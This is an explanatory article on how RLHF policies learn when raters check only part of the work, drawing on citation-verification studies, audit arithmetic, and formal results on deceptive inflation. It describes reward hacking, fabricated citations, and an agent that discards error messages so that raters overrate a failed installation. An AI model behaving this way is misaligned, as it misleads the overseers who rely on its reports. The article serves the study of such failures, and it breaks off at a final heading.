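# What models learn from raters who check only part of the work

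## How ratings train a model, and what partial checking means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one of several stages that turn a language model, which at first only continues text, into an assistant. AI systems now judge outputs too, so "rater" here means either a person or an AI system.

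Some properties of a good output take much longer to check than others. A rater can see in seconds that a research report has a tidy layout and working links, but finding out whether forty cited pages say what the report attributes to them may take an afternoon. If the rater skips that check, the model still trains on the rating, which raises the question of what it learns about the unchecked part of the work.

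### From judgments to a reward

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into three steps: people give feedback, developers fit a reward model to it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule for producing outputs.

Developers have the model produce outputs and ask raters for a score, a ranking or a written comment. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) notes that rankings tend to be easier to collect than scores, since reducing a complicated text to one number is hard and people do it inconsistently. Raters are often asked to choose between two answers to the same request. The resulting data shows that a rater preferred answer A, but not whether the rater opened any of A's sources.

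People cannot affordably judge every output that training produces, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the raters' judgments. The usual basis is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. Each output gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends on the gap between the scores:

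P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.9, the gap is 1.1, and the formula gives A a 0.75 probability of winning a comparison. Scores of 12.0 and 10.9 would give the same probability because the gap is the same.

Fitting works in the opposite direction, inferring scores from choices. For each comparison, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is about 0.29; if the rater chose B, it is about 1.39. Lowering the average loss raises the scores of features that the winning outputs share. If reports won because their links looked good, the reward model learns to give higher scores to reports with good-looking links.

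A standard reward model takes only the request and the output as input, and it does not open links. So even when careful raters have read the sources, their checking affects the policy only to the extent that supported and unsupported claims look different in the text. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe a related problem, which is that reward models trained on millions of human preferences can pick up unintended labelling artifacts and biases.

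In the last step the policy produces fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more probable. Most developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = r − λ · KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty limits how far training can push the policy toward a high score, but it doesn't make the score a better measure.

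That score is a proxy reward, because it stands in for a quality that training does not measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the quality. Lambert describes a typical pattern, called over-optimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while real quality rises for a time and then falls. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy has become better at earning high scores, even on new requests, but the score is an imperfect target. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target.

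### AI judges and their rubrics

AI systems now do much of the judging, and price is a large part of the reason. Lambert puts one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the same judgment from a strong AI model at under a cent. The AI judge commonly works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

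reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Each s is the judge's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight.

Often an AI model writes the criteria as well. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, and the rubric served directly as the reward. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model being trained acted as the judge, with rubric-guided data and few human annotations. Shan and Shao also find signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, but note that the documentation is often incomplete.

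A rubric can look thorough and still have serious gaps. Lambert reprints one with ten criteria for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Among other things, the judge must confirm that there are exactly five artifacts, that each comes from a different culture and period, that the tone is intriguing, and that the format is consistent. No criterion requires the judge to check whether the artifacts exist. The only reference to truth is the word "accurately", in a criterion that also covers clarity and organisation.

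Even a good criterion needs a judge that checks it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that existing AI judges often score a response only by reading it. Its proposed system gives the judge a Python interpreter for constraints that a program can test, but the judge still relies on its own reasoning for matters of meaning. AI judges' preferences can also differ from what matters most in the task. In one case from *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of AI judges on research reports, all three judges gave a report credit for its recent citations and concrete benchmark figures. The test's rubric gave six of its eighteen points to an explanation that this report lacked and its rival covered in full.

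Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a 404 Media report that OpenAI still employs human trainers, under a headline accusing them of cheating with AI. Casper and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that knowledge workers were increasingly passing their work to chatbots. The label "human feedback" is therefore weak evidence that a person read the output.

### A research report and its links

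A research report with cited links makes a convenient example, because its checks fall into a clear order of cost. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built an automatic test around three of them:

- The link opens. A program fetches the address and records success or failure. No judgment is necessary.
- The page is on the topic. An AI judge compares the claim with up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether both concern the same subject.
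- The page supports the claim. The judge looks for the specific facts, numbers and dates, and fails the citation if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves them uncertain.

A citation can also support a claim only in part. The judge in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) sorts citations into full, partial and no support, and a rater in a hurry could easily mistake partial support for full support.

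Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models, current in the spring of 2026, on 130 research questions. For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but 39% to 77% of citations supported their claims, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, 100% of links opened, 94% of pages were on topic, and 48% of citations supported their claims.

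These figures describe finished models, so they cannot show that lax raters caused the gap. Supporting a claim is harder than finding a relevant page, so some gap would appear even under perfect supervision. But the figures do show how much a rater can miss by checking only links and relevance. When GPT-5.4 could make up to 150 tool calls instead of 2, support fell from 79% to 17%, while the link and relevance scores stayed above 92%.

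### Why raters check only part, and in what pattern

Partial verification means judging an output after checking only some of the properties that make it good. Surface features are the properties that are easy to check, such as a working link, length, layout or a confident tone. Deep content is what takes real effort to check, such as whether the source supports the claim or whether the code is correct. The distinction depends on the rater, since a source in Finnish is much easier to check for someone who reads Finnish.

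Sometimes the rater cannot see the content, for example because the cited page is behind a paywall or the rater is an AI system without web access. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using human ratings of two-dimensional renderings. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object, because the raters could not distinguish this from moving toward the object in a flat picture.

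A rater may also have everything in view but be unable to judge it, such as a statistics paper whose tables the rater cannot interpret. More time does not always help. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

In other cases, the rater could check the page, which is free and readable, but doesn't, perhaps because the job pays by the item.

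The remedy depends on why raters check only part of the work. Web access lets them see some missing pages, and better pay or instructions may stop them from rushing, but none of these helps a rater who cannot follow the argument. Casper and colleagues accordingly class hidden content and careless mistakes as tractable problems, and the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental limit of RLHF. The cause matters less for what the policy learns, because in all these cases the rating stops depending on the deep content. Casper and colleagues note that limits on time, attention or care can produce "effective partial observability" even when the rater has all the information.

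Some lapses don't fit neatly under any of these causes. *DeepResearch RewardBench* includes a report on lifelong learning that contained the phrases "60.82% power reduction" and "Nature Communications 2025" but had no references. The judge, a Gemini model, wrote that the citations might be fictional but still rewarded the report for its specificity.

Raters can also spread their checks across outputs in different ways. They may check the same surface features every time and never reach the deeper content. AI judges probably tend to do this. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and AI feedback the reverse, so an AI judge that overlooks unsupported claims in one report will tend to overlook them in others. Alternatively, raters may fully check a random share of outputs, or of the claims in them. This is the audit share, and even a modest one gives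 every unsupported claim some chance of being caught.

A rater who opens three of a report's thirty links checks a tenth of them whether the three are chosen at random each time or are always the first three, so the two patterns are easy to confuse. Choosing at random is an audit, but if the rater always opens the first three, the policy can earn the same rating with twenty-seven bad citations further down.

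The two often occur together in practice. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, consider fields where experts can judge outputs well, but only a small number of them. Their method trains against a proxy reward and stops at the point of over-optimization. Even if the experts judge thoroughly, the policy trains on the proxy between their judgments, including any blind spots the proxy has.

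### Improvement, neglect and faking

Training on partly checked work can still improve the parts raters don't check, because those parts are often good when the checked parts are. For example, the simplest way to produce a link that opens on a relevant page is to find a real page, which may well support the claim. Lambert notes that learning from preferences alone also improves mathematical reasoning and coding, even though the rewards are still proxies.

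Another outcome is neglect, where the policy gets better at what raters check and the rest of its work stays the same or gets worse, because no reward depends on it. Its reports become tidier, for example, while their citations stay just as unreliable. The errors aren't hidden, so a rater who opened the cited pages would find them as easily as before.

Faking goes further, because the outputs change in ways that make raters overestimate them. An invented figure with two decimal places, attributed to a real journal, is harder to doubt than a vague sentence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) calls this deceptive inflation. Shan and Shao describe a crude version, in which a policy claims to have ensured safety without doing any of the work, but they present it as their synthesis of the literature, not an established finding. Faking in this sense requires no intention, because outputs that mislead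 raters become more common if they score well.

Ratings alone cannot distinguish improvement, faking and neglect. Suppose that before training, a full check finds support for 60 of 100 claims, and raters approve those 60 along with 20 of the 40 unsupported ones, for a total of 80. After training, they approve 90. The model could have improved, so that 80 claims are now supported and raters approve half of the other 20. But it could also be that 60 are still supported and raters now approve 30 of the 40 unsupported claims, which looks like faking. Under neglect, support and the raters' error rate would stay about the same, or support would fall, while the report's overall rating rose because of its layout and length.

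An experiment has to check the work in full, before and after training, to measure how much of the deep content is right and what share of the wrong content raters pass. That share can rise even if the policy has not learned to mislead anyone. If training removes the crude errors, the remaining errors are subtle, and raters will miss a larger share of them.

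## What a surface check rewards, worked through with numbers

Suppose two policies each write a research report with ten citations. The careful policy reads its sources. Nine of its links open to pages that support its claims, and the tenth is dead. The hurried policy cites the first page on the topic that its search returns. All ten of its links open, but only five of the pages support its claims. A rater who only opens links gives the careful report 9 points and the hurried one 10.

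Many training algorithms make an output more probable if it scores above the average for the same request. The average here is 9.5, so training moves the model toward hurried reports. The extra working link raised the hurried report's score by a point, and the four extra unsupported claims didn't lower it.

### How unchecked work can still change

Two reports with ten working links get the same score from this rater, even if one has five supported claims and the other has ten. Training therefore exerts no direct pressure on support. It can still change support indirectly, because reports with more working links may also tend to have better or worse support. For a small training step of size η,

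change in average support ≈ η · Cov(score, support)

Cov is the covariance across the reports the model currently writes. It is positive if high-scoring reports tend to have more supported claims, and negative if they tend to have fewer. The formula assumes training can adjust the probability of each report separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for every report, so the formula is only a guide.

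Suppose a model finds half its citations by searching and recalls the other half from memory. Of the searched citations, 95% open and 60% support their claims, while only 40% of the recalled ones open and 15% support their claims. Overall, 37.5% of the citations support their claims. Rewarding links that open teaches the model to search every time, which raises support to 60% even though no rater checked for it. Support then stops improving because there are no recalled citations left for the link check to remove.

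If the covariance is zero, unchecked errors should persist. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained models of one to two billion parameters against small reward models that could not verify facts, and used two larger reward models as their measure of true quality. Answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion earned about the same training reward as answers that did not, but scored much lower with the larger models. After 600 training steps, the policies' tendency to adopt wrong suggestions had barely changed.

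Fabrication followed a different pattern in the same experiments. A reward model built on Qwen scored invented specifics higher than honest uncertainty. Training against it increased how often the models invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns, from 83% to 97% of test questions for one starting model and from 95% to 100% for the other. A reward model built on Llama favoured answers that displayed diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Models trained against it fabricated in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Neither reward model could check facts, so the results depended on which visible features each one happened to favour.

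The covariance is negative when the checked feature competes with the unchecked one. Reading a page uses time and tokens that could have gone into finding another link. Onweller and colleagues found that providers whose models cite more tend to have less accurate citations. GPT-5 Mini produced 1,272 cited claims, and 39% of them had support, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, which cited less. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they must combine many passages, but models from different companies also differ in many other ways.

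Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, avoided that problem by keeping each model fixed and changing only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in models with post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant), but not in base models, which lack it. The difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points across twelve models. A preference model that Naboulsi trained only on surface features of citations preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mostly because they contained more citations. A rater who counts citations would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. But post-trained models may simply be better at following an instruction to cite, and as Naboulsi acknowledges, only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that the reward causes fabrication.

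### Holmstrom and Milgrom on unmeasured tasks

Economists worked out the theory of competing tasks for human employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. How large should the bonus for test scores be? If measurement is exact, or the teacher doesn't mind risk, their formula reduces to

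best bonus = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how quickly the teacher's cost of doing a little more of the unmeasured task rises with effort on the measured task, and C₂₂ is how quickly that cost rises with effort on the unmeasured task.

Whether to reward the measurable part of a job depends on how it interacts with the rest. Suppose each task has a value of 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 1, the full value of the measured task. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best bonus is 0.5. If effort on the two tasks is perfectly interchangeable, C₁₂ equals C₂₂ and the best bonus is zero. If work on basic skills makes the rest of teaching easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger than 1.

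Their Proposition 1 covers a home contractor who can finish on time, which is measurable, or pay attention to detail, which is not. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the contractor can shift effort freely between the two, the best contract pays a fixed wage, because any bonus for speed would draw all the effort to speed.

This result depends on the contractor being willing to do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that pay rises linearly with measured performance and that the agent bears a private cost of effort. A language model has no wage and no such cost. The closest counterpart to a fixed wage is leaving the link score out of training and relying on the model's existing citation habits, which is sensible only if those habits are decent. Training also changes what a model can do easily, whereas a contract doesn't change the contractor's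 costs. A model that learns to search well in order to provide working links may also find supporting pages more easily.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the theory by replacing the private cost with a fixed budget of effort. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the score drives the model, as opposed to goals that it already shares with its designers. If w is the true value of some quality and r is its weight in the score, the model acts as if the quality were worth

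λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and
(1 − λ)w if it does not.

They prove that the model puts less than the ideal effort into qualities the evaluation doesn't cover. For example, suppose links and support matter equally (w = 1 for both), the evaluation covers only links (with r = 1), and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split of effort is 50:50. The model's split is 80:20 in favour of links at λ = 0.5 and 99:1 at λ = 0.9.

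Wang and Huang call this outcome inevitable, but they compare the model with an ideal, not with the same model before training. A model that raises the share of its effort spent on support from 10% to 20% would still fall short of the ideal. They also assume that effort on one quality never improves another, which excludes the case where searching for live links turns up supporting pages. The budget forces a trade-off only if the model uses all of it. A model that stops well short of its token limit could read more sources without giving up any links.

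### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on goals that leave things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a system pursues an incomplete goal as far as it can. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the system's goal includes only some of them. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from growing at once, and each has a lowest possible value, or floor.

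By their Theorem 1, if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in the goal, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The recommender's goal includes only the first two. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. Shifting resources toward revenue and engagement helps at first, and the total reaches 20 when all four attributes equal 5. If the shift continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement rise to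 about 7.1 each and the total drops to 14.1, below the starting 16.

Theorem 2 guarantees harm if, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads somewhere impossible or undesirable. For any level of value, however low, optimisation then ends below it as long as an attribute missing from the goal has a low enough minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the goal never changes and that the system has no inherent concern for what the goal omits.

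Several of these conditions fail for language models. A ten-citation report cannot have fewer than zero supported claims, so the loss has a limit. A model trained on human writing also starts out with some tendency to cite sources that fit. Most importantly, developers stop training before optimisation is complete and usually penalise drift from the starting model. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, 41% to 66% of the final gain in training reward did not show up in their measure of true quality, yet true quality levelled off rather than collapsing, which they credit to the drift penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, quality fell somewhat after its peak.

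Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold the missing attributes constant, which is hard when nobody has a full list of them. The other is to keep revising the goal so that it covers whatever currently matters most. They prove that each revision improves the outcome if the steps are small and the system wastes no resources. For the reports, this would mean making the score depend on support once nearly all links open.

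### Reading a few citations at random

A rater can bring support into the score without reading everything. Let the rater read a random share q of the citations against their sources and deduct p points for each unsupported one. The careful report has one unsupported claim, the one with the dead link, and the hurried report has five. Their expected scores are

careful: 9 − qp
hurried: 10 − 5qp

The careful policy scores higher when 4qp > 1, or qp > 1/4. With a penalty of one point, the rater has to read more than a quarter of all citations. With a penalty of five points, the rater only has to read more than 5%, or about one citation in every two reports.

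| Share read (q) | Penalty (p) | Careful | Hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 9 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The product qp is the expected penalty for each unsupported claim. When it is 0.3, the hurried policy scores below the careful one, but a slightly hurried policy, with ten working links and eight supported claims, beats the careful policy by 9.4 to 8.7. It gives up one supported claim to gain one point before the penalty, which would lower its score only if the expected penalty were above 1. A weak audit therefore deters gross neglect but still rewards milder neglect.

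Among real models, qp might not have to be high to change which one scores better. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had 10.0 working links and 4.8 supported claims per ten citations, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 9.9 and 7.7. Checking only the links slightly favours GPT-5.4, but any qp above about 0.045 puts Claude Opus 4.5 ahead.

The first row of the table shows why a fixed surface check differs in kind from a rare random deep one. If the rater never reads a source, q is zero and no penalty has any effect. Checking the links more thoroughly doesn't help either. If the rater reads sources at random, a larger penalty can partly make up for reading a smaller share of them.

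This works only if the policy cannot predict the rater's choice. Wang and colleagues tested one predictable rule, which triggered an audit whenever two reward models disagreed by more than a set amount. More outputs than expected fell just below the threshold, an excess of 3.6%, but the confidence interval included zero.

### Why a large penalty cannot replace reading

The calculation above uses average scores. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar product determines how audits affect training. It studies coding tasks where a policy could trick a basic test but not a more resource-intensive one. If the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, the audit affects the expected update only through the probability of checking each bad output multiplied by the size of the correction.

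Their random audits also illustrate an expected penalty that is too small to deter faking. In one environment, an undetected fake pass scored 3.5 points, an ordinary failure scored 0.5, and a fake caught by an audit scored −2.5. With 33% of passing outputs audited, a fake still averaged about 1.5 points, more than an ordinary failure. Late in training, 46% to 56% of outputs were fakes, about as many as without audits.

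Raising the penalty has a limited effect because many algorithms also divide each score by the spread of scores in its group. In a group of 16 outputs, this keeps any one output's adjusted score from falling below −3.75, however large the penalty is.

Rare, heavy penalties also make training noisier. Wang and colleagues compared audits of 2%, 5% and 20% of outputs, with fines of 50, 20 and 5 per unit of excess reward, so that audit probability times fine was always 1. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 71.4% of the time with the most frequent audits, but 67.2% with the rarest, barely more than the 66.6% without audits. Wang and colleagues think rare audits helped less partly because a few heavily fined outputs dominated the updates.

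The problem is worse if raters choose between two reports instead of scoring them. If the rater reads 5% of citations and deducts ten points for each unsupported one, the careful policy averages 8.5 and the hurried policy 7.5. But in about 77% of cases the rater catches none of the hurried report's five unsupported claims, so that report scores a perfect 10 and wins. Overall, the hurried report wins about 78% of the comparisons. A larger penalty doesn't change this, because raters record only which report won, not by how much. For any penalty above one point, the careful report wins most comparisons only if the rater reads more than about 15% of the citations.

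Reading must also be accurate. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, give the example of a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook. The link opens and the page covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums. Suppose a judge passes a share f of unsupported citations and wrongly fails a share g of supported ones. In the ten-citation example, the careful policy then wins on average only if

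qp > 1 / (4 · (1 − f − g))

With f = 0.3 and g = 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.42. This assumes that the judge's errors are random. If the judge always passes a certain kind of unsupported claim, q is effectively zero for that kind and those claims are not penalized. Leung and colleagues compared eight AI judges and found that judges with similar overall accuracy could differ substantially in f and g. Training would reinforce whichever errors the chosen judge makes.

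### What a reward model cannot see

All of these calculations assume that the policy is trained directly on the rater's scores. In RLHF, the policy is usually trained on a reward model's scores instead. A standard reward model isn't given the sources, so at best it can predict the average rating of reports that read alike.

Suppose raters read every source, make no mistakes, and find support for 80% of vaguely worded claims and 50% of claims with exact figures. A reward model given only the wording learns to score vague claims at 0.8 and exact figures at 0.5, so a correct figure earns no more than an invented one. The policy then learns to write vaguely. More of its claims may be supported at first, but it gains nothing from making sure that any particular claim is supported.

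The raters' data doesn't determine which visible features the reward model will use as a substitute. Wang and colleagues' Qwen and Llama reward models learned from the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate on new ones, but one gave higher scores to confident specifics and the other to displays of diligence.

A reward model that receives the sources might fix this, though more careful raters cannot. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out that the same wording can be well supported by one set of documents and unsupported by another. Their reward model takes the question, the retrieved documents and the answer, and assigns a label from 1 to 7 for how well the answer uses its evidence. The lowest label means no main claim cites a relevant document, and the highest requires independent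 sources and, where they conflict, a reasoned choice between them.

Training a policy on this reward alone raised the average label that a separate AI judge gave its answers from 2.83 to 4.19. The share of answers labeled 5 or above rose from 19% to 40%. The experiment kept the search results fixed, so the policy could change only its answers. The reward measured how well an answer used its sources, whether or not those sources were correct.

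## A formal theory of raters who see only part of what happened

The raters in the last section's examples scored what they saw and ignored the rest. Real raters often know that something is out of view and guess about it. If a log file doesn't mention a problem, there may not have been one, or nobody may have recorded it. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam and UC Berkeley, works out mathematically how such guesses affect what a policy learns.

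### From the rater's belief to the reward

Suppose an AI agent carries out a task in several steps. Let s stand for everything that happened, and G(s) for the return, which is the total value of the run to the rater. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. They consider which runs s′ could have produced that log, give each a probability B(s′ | O(s)), and judge the log by its expected return:

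G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

This is the observed return. Two runs that leave the same log have the same observed return, however different their true returns are.

When the rater compares two logs, the probability of each choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with observed returns as the scores. The rater therefore knows what they want and errs only through noise and missing information. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic because real raters have other weaknesses.

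A standard learner does not account for what the rater missed, so the score differences it infers from comparisons are differences in observed return. Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) its average observed return. If the same events always produce the same observation and comparison data is unlimited, a policy that maximises J_obs is optimal according to RLHF (Proposition 4.1). Training then rewards a policy for making the rater believe that good things happened. Direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

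### Hidden error messages

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The agent can let the log record any errors or add an instruction that discards them. If it discards them and the CUDA installation fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

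The drivers alone are worth 1. With CUDA successfully installed, the total is 11. A failure that appears in the log brings the total to −4, and a hidden failure brings it to −4 − r, where r is how much the rater minds the hiding. Let p be the chance that the installation succeeds, and h the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. The observed return of that log is

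(1 − h) · 1 + h · (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

With r = 1 and h = 0.5, the silent log looks worth −2 and a logged failure looks worth −4, its true value. A hidden failure is really worth −5, yet the rater would prefer it to the logged one about 88% of the time.

The table gives the true average return of three policies for r = 1, then the return as it appears to raters with different levels of suspicion.

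| Chance of success | Return | Stop after drivers | Install and log errors | Install and hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | true | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | observed, h = 0.5 | −2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | observed, h = 0.9 | −4.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | true | 1.0 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| 0.1 | observed, h = 0.5 | −2.0 | −2.5 | −0.7 |
| 0.1 | observed, h = 0.9 | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

When the installation has an even chance of success, the best policy is to try it and log any errors. Training finds that policy only if the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The threshold is h = 5/(5 + r), which is 5/6 here. If the rater minded hiding much more, with r = 20, a suspicion above 20% would be enough.

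When the chance of success is only 0.1, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. A trusting rater again leads it to hide errors. A suspicious rater leads it to attempt the installation with errors visible, even though it will probably fail, because stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure. No level of suspicion leads the agent to stop. Hiding errors always looks better to the rater than stopping, by p(10 + h(5 + r)), because stopping always leaves the suspicious log and hiding errors leaves it only when the installation fails.

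### Why the rater's errors must favour the trained policy

For any run, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which the observed return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Lang and colleagues then define two failures relative to a reference policy, for which they use the truly best policy, π*:

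- Deceptive inflation: Ē⁺ is higher than under π*, and so is J_obs.
- Overjustification: Ē⁻ is lower than under π*, and so is J.

Hiding errors at p = 0.5 and h = 0.5 is deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates this policy by 1.5 on average and would have judged the best policy correctly. At p = 0.1 and h = 0.9, attempting an installation that will probably fail, with any errors left visible, is overjustification. The rater would have underestimated stopping by 5.4. Attempting the installation avoids that underestimate but lowers the true return by 3.5. The paper compares overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

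Theorem 4.5 compares a policy π_obs that maximises J_obs but not J with a policy π* that maximises J but not J_obs. If observations are deterministic, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. A run cannot be both overestimated and underestimated, so G_obs − G always equals E⁺ − E⁻. Averaged over a policy's runs, this becomes

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

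Subtracting the equation for π* from the one for π_obs and rearranging gives

[J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)]
= [Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)]

Both brackets on the first line are positive, because each policy is the best by its own measure. So at least one bracket on the second line must also be positive, which means either more overestimation or less underestimation. For the hidden errors, the first line is 1.0 + 0.5 and the second is 1.5 + 0.

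A commenter in a forum discussion called the core point trivial. If two outcomes look the same but differ in value, no reward based on appearances can make a policy prefer the better one. In an example from the paper, outcomes b and c look identical, c is the best of three outcomes, and an agent that aims for c sometimes ends up with a instead. Whatever the raters do, the agent never learns to aim for c. If they score the shared appearance above a, training settles on b, because aiming for b never produces a. If they score it below a, training settles on a.

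The theorem shows that when training picks the wrong policy, the rater's errors shift in that policy's favour. This doesn't follow merely from outcomes looking alike, since the policy might then be indifferent between them and the rater's errors could fall either way. The theorem doesn't determine the size of the shift or which of the two failures will occur, because those depend on the details of the task, as in the installation example.

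Little in the proof is specific to RLHF. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, said on episode 33 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP that he expects the same trade-off wherever a system maximises how good people believe the world to be. The equation also holds if G_obs is an AI judge's score.

The theorem compares a policy with the best policy, not with the model before training. A policy can improve during training and still show deceptive inflation relative to the best policy, so the theorem doesn't predict that raters will make more mistakes after training than before. But the underlying equation holds for any two policies, including the model before and after training. If raters approve more claims after training but no more claims have support, then raters either approve more unsupported claims or reject fewer supported ones.

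A policy can also be a good choice even if the rater overestimates it. In another of the paper's examples, the rater overestimates the chosen action because it looks like a better one. That better action is too risky to attempt, so the chosen action is still the best available.

### Needlessly long logs

The paper's other installation example reverses what a missing log entry means. The agent installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if there is an error, so a log that doesn't mention it could mean that the installation worked or that the agent never tried it. A "verbose" setting also records success, but it produces a long log that the rater would rather not see.

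Compared with having Python alone, a quiet success is worth 5, a failure −1, and a success with a long log 5 − r. Let t be the rater's trust, the probability they give to a quiet success when the log doesn't mention NumPy. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the average returns are:

| Return | Skip NumPy | Install, default log | Install, verbose log |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Observed, t = 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
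| Observed, t = 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.5 |

The agent skips the installation when the rater's trust t is above (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, which is 0.3 here, and produces long logs when t is below it. The best policy, installing with the default log, never scores highest, because a quiet success earns the same credit as skipping the installation, and skipping carries no risk of a visible failure.

Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by training small reward functions on the choices of a simulated rater, for many combinations of penalty and belief. The learned behaviour switched where the formulas predicted, except in four settings of the NumPy example. The simulations confirm the derivation, but they involved no people or language models, so they provide no evidence about how real raters form beliefs.

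On the AXRP episode, Emmons agreed that overjustification can be seen as a drawback that a cautious rater accepts to get proof that the agent is behaving well. He wasn't sure it was worth worrying about in itself. The incentive behind it also encourages an agent to report good work that the rater would otherwise miss.

### Beliefs that change with the policy

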